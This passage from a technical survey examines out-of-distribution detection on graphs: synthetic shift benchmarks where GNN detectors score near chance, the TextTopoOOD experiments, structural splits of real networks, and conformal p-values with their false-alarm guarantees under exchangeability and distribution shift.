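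| Structure | Links of OOD nodes more often join nodes with the same role | All features, each node's number of links, and the number of links between each pair of classes |
| Unseen classes | The typical features of each class rotate by 60° towards a new direction | All links and the noise |
| Combined | The feature and structure shifts affect the same nodes | As for the separate shifts, except that both features and links change |

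The structure shift swaps the ends of two links, so that a–b and c–d become a–d and c–b. Every node keeps its number of links, and the number of links between ID and OOD nodes stays fixed. The procedure always accepts a swap that gives OOD nodes more same-role links. If a swap replaces one same-role link with a mixed one, the procedure accepts it with probability e⁻² ≈ 14%.

Cai and colleagues generated ten datasets for each level of homophily. They trained and tuned the detectors on separate ID graphs, then used them to score the nodes of an unlabelled test graph.

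### Results at chance

For the feature, structure and combined shifts, every detector's average AUROC was between 48.9% and 51.5% at every level of homophily. If the scores were random, we would expect these 72 averages to range from roughly 48.7% to 51.3%, so there is no sign that any detector detected any of these shifts.

The table shows the percentage of OOD nodes that each detector accepted on the high-homophily graphs when it accepted 95% of ID nodes. A random score would accept about 95% of OOD nodes. For unseen classes, the averages ranged from 45.1% to 63.6%.

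| | Feature | Structure | Combined | Unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 94.2 | 94.7 | 94.9 | 89.0 |
| Energy | 94.5 | 94.5 | 94.6 | 90.3 |
| GNNSafe | 94.3 | 95.2 | 95.2 | 90.4 |
| NODESAFE | 94.5 | 94.8 | 94.7 | 91.6 |
| GOLD | 94.4 | 94.7 | 94.8 | 91.6 |
| TIDE | 94.5 | 94.8 | 94.9 | 91.0 |
| DeGEM | 95.1 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 89.3 |
| GPN | 94.5 | 94.7 | 94.7 | 90.8 |

TIDE accepted only 23% of OOD papers when Wang and colleagues tested it on Cora with regenerated links, but here it accepts 95% of nodes with rewired links. The GNN behind MSP, energy and GNNSafe classified 98.4% of ID nodes correctly on the high-homophily graphs, yet its energy score had an AUROC of only 60.8% for unseen classes, so a poor classifier does not explain the weak detection.

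D1, one of two simple statistical scores used for comparison, fits a Gaussian to each class's raw features in the training data and gives high scores to nodes in low-density regions. It ignores links, yet it reached an AUROC of about 80% for unseen classes at every level of homophily. On graphs where class has no effect on linking, D1 scored 79.5%, while GPN, which also estimates densities, scored 61.1%. A likely reason is that GPN estimates densities from representations trained to separate the known classes, and these may not preserve the direction in which the new classes differ.

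D2 multiplies a node's features by those of each neighbour, averages the results, and flags nodes whose average is unusually high or low. It performed near chance on the structure shift, although that shift changes which features occur together across links. The change is too small to detect amid ordinary variation in the neighbours' classes, because a neighbour of the same class adds 9 to the product on average, while one with the same role adds only 1.

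### Were the shifts detectable at all?

Missing a shift is a detector's failure only if the shift leaves a usable trace. Cai and colleagues define three reference scores that use knowledge of the generator, one each for feature, structure and unseen-class shift. These scores would show how detectable each shift was, but the survey reports results only for D1 and D2. For two of the shifts, we can calculate the limit on detection from the formulas.

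In the feature shift, ID and OOD nodes follow bell curves with the same centre and shape but different orientations. The best possible score is the ratio of the two densities, and for a rotation of θ its AUROC is

1/2 + 3 sin θ / (2 √(9 sin² θ + 16)).

This gives 73% at 45°, the benchmark's strongest setting, 68% at 30° and 60% at 15°. Even someone who knows exactly what to look for can therefore detect the strongest feature shift only moderately well. A detector that isn't given this information has to use all 16 features, most of which haven't changed. By a similar calculation, D1 should reach only about 54%.

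Unseen classes are much easier to detect in principle. The 60° rotation moves a class's typical features by three standard deviations, which puts the upper limit on detection at about 98%. D1 reaches only 80% because it has no information about which direction matters, and the GNN detectors score much lower.

Message passing probably explains much of this gap. Suppose a GNN replaces a node's features with the average over the node and its 12 neighbours. The node's own features then make up a thirteenth of the result, and about half of its neighbours are OOD whether or not the node itself is. The next table gives the highest AUROC, in percent, that any score could reach before and after this averaging. The last column is for a test in which every node of a high-homophily graph is OOD and the ID nodes are in a separate graph.

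| | Own features | Averaged, half the nodes OOD at random | Averaged, whole graph OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature shift | 73 | 52 | 73 |
| Unseen classes | 98 | at most 72 | over 99 |

One round of averaging makes the feature shift almost undetectable in this benchmark. A second round would dilute each node's own features further, unless the GNN has a separate path for them.

The structure shift is harder to assess. If the rewiring ran long enough to settle, about 88% of an OOD node's links would be to nodes with the same role. But ID nodes have OOD neighbours too, so about 69% of their links would also be to same-role nodes. The roles are only partly visible in the features, because each role moves them by just one standard deviation. Without a result for the role-based reference score, we can't tell how strong a signal the detectors missed.

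### Where the OOD nodes are

The last column of the table describes the usual test for feature and structure shifts. The GNNSafe protocol, which Xu and colleagues still used in September 2026, keeps the altered network separate from the original, so averaging strengthens the evidence instead of diluting it.

The synthetic benchmark is close to the opposite extreme. Its OOD nodes are a random half of the graph, so an OOD node is no more likely to link to another OOD node than to an ID node. It therefore doesn't meet GRASP's condition for score propagation to help, which is that links within each group are sufficiently more common than links between groups. Consistent with this, propagating energy with GNNSafe lowered the AUROC for unseen classes from 59.9% to 57.5% on graphs where class has no effect on linking.

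This difference can't fully explain the results. On Cora's regenerated links, plain energy, which doesn't propagate scores, had an AUROC of 72%. The feature shift would also be hard to detect with a classifier even if it affected the whole graph, because it changes only directions that aren't useful for classification.

### Whether the change affects the evidence for a class

*Text Meets Topology* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) isolates this last point in an experiment on real networks. The paper introduces TextTopoOOD, a benchmark of 11 networks whose nodes carry text, such as citation networks with abstracts and shopping networks with product reviews. One test keeps every text and every link but swaps the texts between nodes, either within classes, so that a paper on neural networks gets the abstract of another paper on neural networks, or between classes.

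The table gives AUROC in percent on Cora for this test and several others. TNT-OOD is the paper's own detector.

| Change to Cora | Energy | GNNSafe | TNT-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts exchanged within topics | 54.2 | 56.7 | 66.7 |
| Texts exchanged between topics | 90.5 | 96.2 | 97.1 |
| Features mixed with other papers', 50% | 78.2 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| Features mixed with other papers', 90% | 92.9 | 97.2 | 98.4 |
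| Links regenerated, mild | 74.0 | 81.5 | 79.1 |
| Links regenerated, strong | 84.2 | 97.0 | 97.4 |
| Links between moderately similar texts | 86.0 | 97.5 | 97.3 |
| Links between very similar texts | 68.1 | 87.9 | 85.8 |

The first two rows use the same texts and links, and in both the whole network is OOD. Detection is almost perfect when the exchange puts an abstract among citations to other topics. But when the abstract still matches the topic of its neighbours, energy and GNNSafe do little better than chance, much as they do on the synthetic structure shift. This is the best evidence that these scores respond mainly to conflicting or weakened evidence about the class, and only slightly to unfamiliar combinations of text and links.

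The other rows fit this explanation. The strong setting for regenerated links makes two papers on different topics more likely to cite each other than two on the same topic. If Cora's seven topics were equally common, only about 9% of the new links would connect papers on the same topic. The last two rows show results after replacing every link with a new one between papers whose texts have a chosen similarity. The more similar the linked texts, the harder the change is to detect, presumably because papers with similar texts tend to share a topic, so the links between them support the right class. With very similar texts, the energy detector scores 68% even though every link is new.

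The size of the change also matters. Mixing in more of other papers' features raises the AUROC of all three detectors in the table, and the standard test for feature shift is the extreme case because it replaces a paper's features completely. Some side effects also remain, since the benchmark's medium level of regeneration increases the number of entries in Cora's edge list from 10,556 to 11,690.

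### TNT-OOD: comparing a text with its surroundings

TNT-OOD is an attempt to detect mismatches that leave the class clear. It builds two representations of each node and checks whether they agree:

1. A GCN summarises the node's position in the network.
2. An attention mechanism uses this summary to decide how much weight to give each neighbour's text, then adds the weighted texts to the node's own.
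3. A second network, called a hypernetwork, takes the result and produces a separate set of weights for each node, which transforms the node's text into a text representation.
4. Another GCN layer mixes the text representations of neighbouring nodes into a graph representation.

The model is trained to make each node's text representation closer to that node's graph representation than to those of other nodes. The OOD score is the energy minus a multiple of the agreement between the node's two representations, averaged over neighbours as in GNNSafe.

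When texts are exchanged within topics, TNT-OOD improves on GNNSafe by 10 points on Cora and 15 on CiteSeer, where it reaches 75.9%. The gain is consistent with its design, but the agreement term in its score may not be the main reason. Removing that term lowered AUROC only from 91.7% to 91.4% in an ablation averaged over Cora's shifts other than held-out classes. The paper gives no separate ablation for exchanged texts.

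Some detectors also score poorly in TextTopoOOD. Averaged over all tests on the arXiv network, plain energy had an AUROC of 77%, while GNNSafe had 37% and TNT-OOD 48%. TNT-OOD reached 78% without propagation. On Reddit, a network of users who reply to each other, energy was at chance and GNNSafe reached 57%.

### Two shifts at once

In the synthetic benchmark, combining two undetected shifts produced a third undetected shift. TextTopoOOD gives a very different result for TNT-OOD on CiteSeer:

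| | AUROC, percent | OOD papers accepted, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Mild regeneration of links | 71.9 | 73.5 |
| 50% mixing of features | 84.2 | 38.1 |
| Both | 94.1 | 16.5 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that combined shifts amplify the mismatch between a node's text and its position, but the result also fits a simpler explanation, in which the effects of the two shifts add. Suppose the scores of ID and OOD papers follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and each shift raises the scores of OOD papers by a fixed amount. AUROCs of 71.9% and 84.2% then correspond to increases of 0.82 and 1.42 standard deviations. Their sum, 2.24, gives an AUROC of 94.3%, almost exactly the observed figure.

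Adding the shifts' separate effects on the score also reconciles the two benchmarks. If neither shift changes the score on its own, their combined effect is zero. So a joint shift is easier to detect only if at least one of its parts changes the score and the other doesn't change it in the opposite direction.

### Objections to the synthetic benchmark

The random placement of OOD nodes is probably the benchmark's least realistic feature, because papers on a new topic usually cite each other and fraudulent accounts often work in groups. Scattered OOD nodes do occur, for example when someone takes over individual accounts on a social network, and the benchmark is better evidence about such cases than about new communities.

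Another objection is that the feature shift is harmless by design. It leaves the probability of each class given a node's features unchanged, so a classifier that relies on those features need not abstain. The benchmark labels the shifted nodes OOD because they come from the altered source, but whether a detector should flag them depends on the task, as with the Twitch regions.

The comparison with D1 is also somewhat unfair. D1 assumes that each class follows a bell curve with the same spread, which is almost exactly how the benchmark generates its features. Real text fits that assumption less well. TextTopoOOD tests the Mahalanobis score, which also measures distance from the centre of each class, and the score's average AUROC on Cora was only 42%. For abstracts corrupted with antonyms and typing errors it was 25%, so the corrupted papers usually scored as more familiar than the originals.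 D1's result is good evidence that the GNN detectors missed a signal in the synthetic features, but it gives little reason to expect D1 to work on a citation network.

Graphs of 1,200 nodes may also be too small to train the more complex detectors well. For three of these, TIDE, DeGEM and GOLD, the versions tested are variants of the released code, so their results may not reflect the best each method can do. DeGEM looks particularly unstable. The percentage of unseen-class nodes it accepted had a standard deviation of up to 9.5 points, compared with under 3 for every other detector. But small graphs and altered code can't explain why MSP and energy failed on the feature and structure shifts, since both are simple formulas applied to a classifier that was 98% accurate.

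The benchmark omits several detectors whose designs might suit it better. GEBM scores a node's own features separately from its neighbourhood, which would avoid some of the dilution, and TopoOOD detects differences between neighbours. Their scores still depend on a classifier's outputs or representations, so it isn't clear that either would detect a change in irrelevant directions.

### Splitting real graphs by their structure

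Instead of altering a graph, *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts* (2023) divides the nodes of an existing one. No features or links change, but the ID and OOD nodes occupy different kinds of positions. The paper uses three properties:

- **Popularity** is a node's PageRank, the share of time that a random walk through the network spends there. Popular nodes are ID. This imitates a citation network whose most cited papers get labels first.
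- **Locality** is the same measure for a walk that keeps restarting from the most popular node. Nodes near that starting point are ID, as when a web crawler has explored only one region.
- **Density** is the share of a node's neighbour pairs that are linked, as in the TopoOOD tests. High values again count as ID.

In the main tests, half of the nodes are ID, the 10% just beyond the boundary are used for validation, and the most extreme 40% form the OOD test set. The table gives results, averaged over eight networks, for a GCN whose OOD score is the entropy of its predicted probabilities.

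| | Popularity | Locality | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of accuracy on OOD nodes, in points | 4.4 | 13.6 | 5.5 |
| AUROC, percent | 81.4 | 85.7 | 52.1 |
| Lowest and highest AUROC | 68.0–92.1 | 66.3–93.3 | 36.0–81.6 |
| AUROC with only 10% of nodes OOD | 79.3 | 73.0 | 63.2 |

A basic entropy score thus detects the popularity and locality shifts well, while eight detectors failed on the synthetic structure shift. Differences between the shifts help explain this. Unpopular nodes have fewer links, so a GNN averages over fewer neighbours and its predictions are likely to be less certain. The synthetic rewiring keeps every node's number of links fixed, which removes this signal. Splitting by locality also changes the class proportions considerably and places OOD nodes far from any labelled node, often next to each other. On CoraML, a citation network, the entropy score reached 87% for locality.

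The accuracy figures also show that a shift that lowers accuracy more is not always easier to detect. Accuracy falls slightly more on the density split than on the popularity split, but the entropy score is near chance at detecting the density split.

The paper attributes the poor result for density to a known limitation of standard GNNs, which can't count triangles. That would explain the average AUROC of nearly 50%, but not the individual scores of 82% on CoraML and 36% on a large network of Amazon products. A more complete explanation may be that low-density nodes include two opposite kinds. A node with a single link has a density of zero, and a hub with thousands of links usually has a density close to zero because few of its neighbours are linked to each other. If the GNN's predictions are uncertain for the first kind and confident for the second, the AUROC will depend on which kind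 is more common among a network's OOD nodes.

More elaborate uncertainty estimates did not do better overall. Among six methods, the entropy score had the best average rank for popularity (1.4) and an ensemble had the best for locality (1.1). GPN averaged 3.3 for popularity and 3.9 for locality. All of these networks have high homophily, which GPN was designed for, so the choice of networks doesn't explain why it ranked lower.

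The same experiments provide evidence that predicting well can conflict with detecting shifts. A GNN modified to give a node's own features more independence was more accurate than the original on popularity-based OOD nodes in five of seven networks and tied in the other two, but its entropy score was worse at detecting those nodes in all seven. For locality, detection was worse in six networks and tied in one. The conflict is not inevitable, since for density the modified GNN was again more accurate on OOD nodes in five networks and tied in two, and was also the better detector in four of the seven.

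## Can the rate of false alarms be guaranteed?

An energy of −3 may be ordinary in one network and extreme in another, so a user can't choose a threshold from the score alone. Conformal testing sets the threshold by comparing new scores with those of held-out in-distribution items. Under one main assumption, this limits the average rate of false alarms for any score, even one that detects out-of-distribution items poorly.

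### From a score to a p-value

The method needs n calibration items, which are ID items that played no part in building the detector. The p-value of a new item is

p = (number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score + 1) / (n + 1).

Suppose 3 of 99 calibration scores are at least as high as the new item's score. Then p = (3 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.04, so the detector rejects the item at the 5% level. If the new item is ID, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. Only the top five places give a p-value of 0.05 or less, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%.

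This 5% is an average over possible calibration sets. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives the distribution of the false alarm rate for a single set. With 99 calibration items, its standard deviation is about 2 percentage points, and about one set in 40 gives a rate above 10%. With 999 items, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points. The paper also proposes increasing the p-values so that they are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 calibration items, this adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038.

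The guarantee doesn't ensure that a detector catches OOD items. A detector that assigns random scores meets it by flagging 5% of ID items and 5% of OOD items. Conformal p-values keep the ranking of the scores, apart from ties, so they can't help the detectors that performed at chance on the synthetic benchmark separate ID from OOD items.

Even with a 5% false alarm rate, most alarms can be false. If 10 of 1,000 test nodes are OOD, the detector will flag about 50 ID nodes, so even if it catches all ten OOD nodes, five out of six alarms are false. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected proportion of alarms that are false. It sorts the m p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kα/m, and flags those k items. Bates and colleagues prove that this keeps the expected proportion at or below α, even though all the p-values share one calibration set. Their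 proof assumes that the ID test items are independent, which linked nodes usually are not. The procedure also needs many calibration items. To flag ten of 1,000 nodes with α = 10%, all ten must have p-values of 0.001 or less, which requires at least 999 calibration scores.

### Prediction sets have a different purpose

Most conformal work on graphs concerns prediction sets, which list the plausible classes for a node. The method scores every candidate label, for example by one minus its predicted probability, and compares this score with the scores of the calibration nodes' true labels. It keeps the labels with p-values above α. With α = 10%, the set contains the true label at least 90% of the time on average, a percentage called the coverage. For example, a paper with topic probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 has scores of 0.33, 0.76 and 0.91. If the calibration scores give a cut-off of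 0.8, its set contains the first two topics.

The size of a prediction set is an unreliable sign of whether a node is OOD, because a paper on an unseen topic may get a set with a single, wrong topic, and an ambiguous ID paper may get a large set. An empty set is more informative. An ID node's set can be empty only if it omits the true label, so at 90% coverage, flagging empty sets causes false alarms for at most 10% of ID nodes. But some versions of the method always include the most probable class, so their sets are never empty.

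To limit missed OOD items as well, a method needs labelled examples of them. Bai, Zheng and Zeng (2025), in *CRC-SGAD*, use labelled anomalies to set one threshold and labelled normal nodes to set another, and give some nodes both labels, normal and anomalous. With a GCN on the Yelp network, the method missed 9.9% of anomalies and flagged 9.8% of normal nodes, within its limits of 10%, but 69% of nodes got both labels. The limit on missed anomalies covers only anomalies like the labelled ones, so the method could miss more than 10% of a new kind of fraud.

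### When are linked nodes exchangeable?

The main assumption is exchangeability, which means that reordering the items doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, but so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though each card changes the odds for the next. Whole graphs sampled independently meet the condition easily, as *On the Temperature of Bayesian Graph Neural Networks for Conformal Prediction* (2023) points out.

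Huang, Jin and colleagues proved in *Uncertainty Quantification over Graph with Conformalized Graph Neural Networks* (2023) that randomly splitting linked nodes into calibration and test sets is enough for the guarantee to hold. The GNN can train on the features and links of every node, but not on the labels of calibration or test nodes. After training, every node's score is fixed, and only the split is random. A test node's score is therefore equally likely to have any rank among the calibration scores, however strongly the nodes depend on each other. This argument doesn't assume homophily, and *HeAD-CP* (2026) uses the same reasoning for networks where linked nodes often differ.

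The scores must not depend on which nodes are in the calibration set. A GNN is usually more confident about nodes whose labels it learned from, so calibrating on training nodes would set the threshold too low. GRASP adds links between training nodes, which would have a similar effect if some of those nodes were also used for calibration.

The proof concerns prediction sets, but the same argument applies to an OOD test if the calibration nodes are a random sample of the ID nodes in the test network. OOD neighbours then affect calibration and test scores alike. In practice, the known ID nodes may all lie far from a new community. Suppose 10% of ID test nodes border that community, and the detector flags 40% of them but only 5% of the others. The overall false alarm rate is then 8.5%. A random calibration sample would bring the overall rate back to 5%, but border nodes could still be flagged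 far more often than other ID nodes. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) extends conformal theory to coverage within separate communities of a graph.

### Nodes that arrive later

New nodes send messages to old ones, so calibration scores go out of date as a network grows. Suppose a detector averages energies over a node and its neighbours, and the individual energies are independent and normally distributed. Averages over more neighbours vary less. If each node had two neighbours at calibration and has eight now, a threshold that flagged 5% of ID nodes would now flag only 0.2%. The detector may also miss more OOD nodes.

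In *Conformal Inductive Graph Neural Networks*, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2024) recompute the calibration scores on the current graph before each prediction. They prove that this restores coverage if nodes arrive in random order. On CoraML, coverage differed from the 90% target by 5.9 percentage points with the old scores and by 0.3 points with the recomputed ones.

Random node order is unrealistic for large networks, because it implies that the number of links is zero or grows with the square of the number of nodes. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski therefore also consider links that arrive in random order. Nodes with many links then tend to appear earlier, so each calibration node gets a weight of one divided by its number of links. In this test on CoraML, coverage was off by 6.9 points with old scores, 3.9 with recomputed scores and 1.9 with recomputed scores that were also weighted.

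Recomputing the scores corrects only the side effects of message passing. A citation network grows in date order, not at random, and its newer papers may differ from older ones in ways that recomputing can't correct. An earlier method, from *Distribution Free Prediction Sets for Node Classification* (2022), calibrates each prediction on nearby nodes, which are more likely to be similar. But Zargarbashi and Bojchevski found that many nodes in sparse networks have no calibration nodes nearby. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction for Temporal Graph Neural Networks* (2025) analyses how far coverage can fall when a network changes over time, and uses weights to limit the drop.

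If the true label becomes known after each prediction, a method can adjust its threshold without assuming exchangeability. *Graph-Localized Coverage for Conformal Prediction on Inductive Graphs* (Xu, Lu and Giannakis, 2026) introduces GLocalCP, which raises the threshold after every miss and lowers it after every success. With a target of 90% and a step size of 0.05, a miss raises the threshold by 0.045 and a success lowers it by 0.005, so the changes cancel out only when there is one miss for every nine successes. GLocalCP also makes a local adjustment that affects similar nodes most. The difference between actual and target coverage shrinks in proportion to 1/√N over N predictions, but a run of errors can still follow a sudden shift. An OOD detector could use the same rule only if someone later checked whether each node was ID, including the nodes the detector had accepted.

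### Weights for covariate shift and label shift

Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 that weights can restore coverage under covariate shift, when P(Y|X) stays the same (recounted in Akansha, 2024, *Conditional Shift-Robust Conformal Prediction for Graph Neural Network*). Each item counts in proportion to w(x) = P_T(x) / P_S(x), its probability in the target divided by its probability in the source. In the opening example, suppose the three calibration items with high scores have a weight of 3, and all other items, including the new one, have a weight of 1. The p-value rises from 0.04 to (3 · 3 + 1) / (3 · 3 + 96 + 1) = 0.09, because high scores are less surprising when such items are more common in the target.

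Under label shift, each class's weight is its target share divided by its source share. Suppose two topics are equally common in the source, and prediction sets miss the true label for 18% of papers on topic 1 and 2% of papers on topic 0, an average of 10%. If topic 1 grows to 70% of papers in the target, the average miss rate rises to 13.2%. Weighting topic 1 by 1.4 and topic 0 by 0.6 would correct the threshold.

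Using a separate threshold for each class makes weights unnecessary, because coverage within a class doesn't depend on how common that class is. However, it requires enough labelled nodes in every class. Weighting and per-class thresholds both assume that the distribution of scores within each class stays the same, but message passing can shift it when the mix of neighbours changes.

In practice, the weights are unknown and must be estimated. *In-Context Graphical Inference* (2026) proves that the coverage guarantee for whole graphs holds with the true weights but weakens with estimated ones. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) estimates the weights with a classifier that predicts which population an item came from, and its guarantee requires this classifier to be the best possible one. For label shift, the weights can come from the class-ratio estimates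 described earlier, under the same assumptions.

If P(X) and P(Y|X) both change, unlabelled target data may not be enough to choose the right correction. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift*, compares weighting alone with a method that also adjusts the model's predictions. When the assumed form of the shift was correct and the target inputs were informative about it, the adjustment shortened prediction intervals by about 30% and kept coverage close to the target level. In other synthetic tests it greatly reduced coverage, and on real data it did not consistently help. Choi considers it an open problem to decide, without target labels, when to use the adjustment.

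For an OOD test, weighting also changes which items count as familiar. If we weight Twitch calibration users to match another region perfectly, the test will accept about 95% of users from that region. This makes the weighting unsuitable if the aim is to detect users from other regions.

### Structure shift

Weights are less useful when the pattern of connections changes. In the citation example, if authors stop favouring papers on their own topic, having mostly topic 1 neighbours no longer makes a paper more likely to be on topic 1. If the input includes a node's surroundings, P(Y|X) has therefore changed, and weights based on the inputs can't correct for that.

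A guarantee seems more achievable when the target nodes come from another region of the same graph. Damke and Hüllermeier designed their location weights for this case, but they tested them on class proportions, not on coverage.

Akansha's method, CondSR, addresses only bias in the training data. The calibration and test nodes come from the same distribution, so the ordinary coverage guarantee holds with or without CondSR's special training. That training reduced the size of prediction sets by up to 48%.

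The most reliable remedy is to draw new calibration nodes at random from the target graph. The guarantee then holds on average, whatever has shifted. Calibrating prediction sets requires the true classes of these nodes, but calibrating an OOD test only requires confirming that they are ID.

### CGOD and detectors that keep adapting

*Conformal graph-level out-of-distribution detection with adaptive data augmentation* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal testing to whole graphs. *Conformalized Adversarial Attack Detection for Graph Neural Networks* (Ennadir, Alkhatib and colleagues) had already used conformal p-values to detect graphs that an attacker had altered. Lin and colleagues' method, CGOD, creates several modified versions of each graph's representation, scores each version and combines the scores. It learns which modifications to use based on how consistent the scores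 are and how diverse the representations are.

Cai and colleagues explain that CGOD learns these modifications on one set of ID graphs and calculates p-values with a separate calibration set. If it used the same graphs for both, learning could make those graphs' scores unusually low, and new ID graphs would cause too many false alarms. The guarantee also requires the calibration graphs and future ID graphs to be exchangeable. A laboratory would violate this condition if it started screening different families of molecules but still regarded them as ID.

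Some other detectors change how they compute scores during use. D2GO, for example, keeps one collection of test graphs that it classifies as ID and another that it classifies as OOD, and updates both as it runs. It adjusts each new graph's score by the graph's similarity to the two collections. As Cai and colleagues point out, every update therefore changes the scoring rule, even if the GNN's weights stay fixed.

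Suppose ID scores follow a bell curve, and an update raises them by half a standard deviation. If the calibration scores are from before the update, a test at the 5% level will flag 12.6% of ID graphs. Recomputing the calibration scores removes this error but may not restore the guarantee, because test graphs, unlike calibration graphs, influenced the update. For instance, if D2GO mistakenly adds an ID test graph to its OOD collection, test graphs similar to it will get higher scores.

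A detector can adapt and keep its guarantee if it stops adapting before calibration and is calibrated on ID graphs that were not used for adaptation. The guarantee then applies to later test graphs until the next update. The detector can also keep its guarantee by adapting on calibration and test graphs together, without using any information about which is which. Huang and colleagues require this condition for nodes in a single network.
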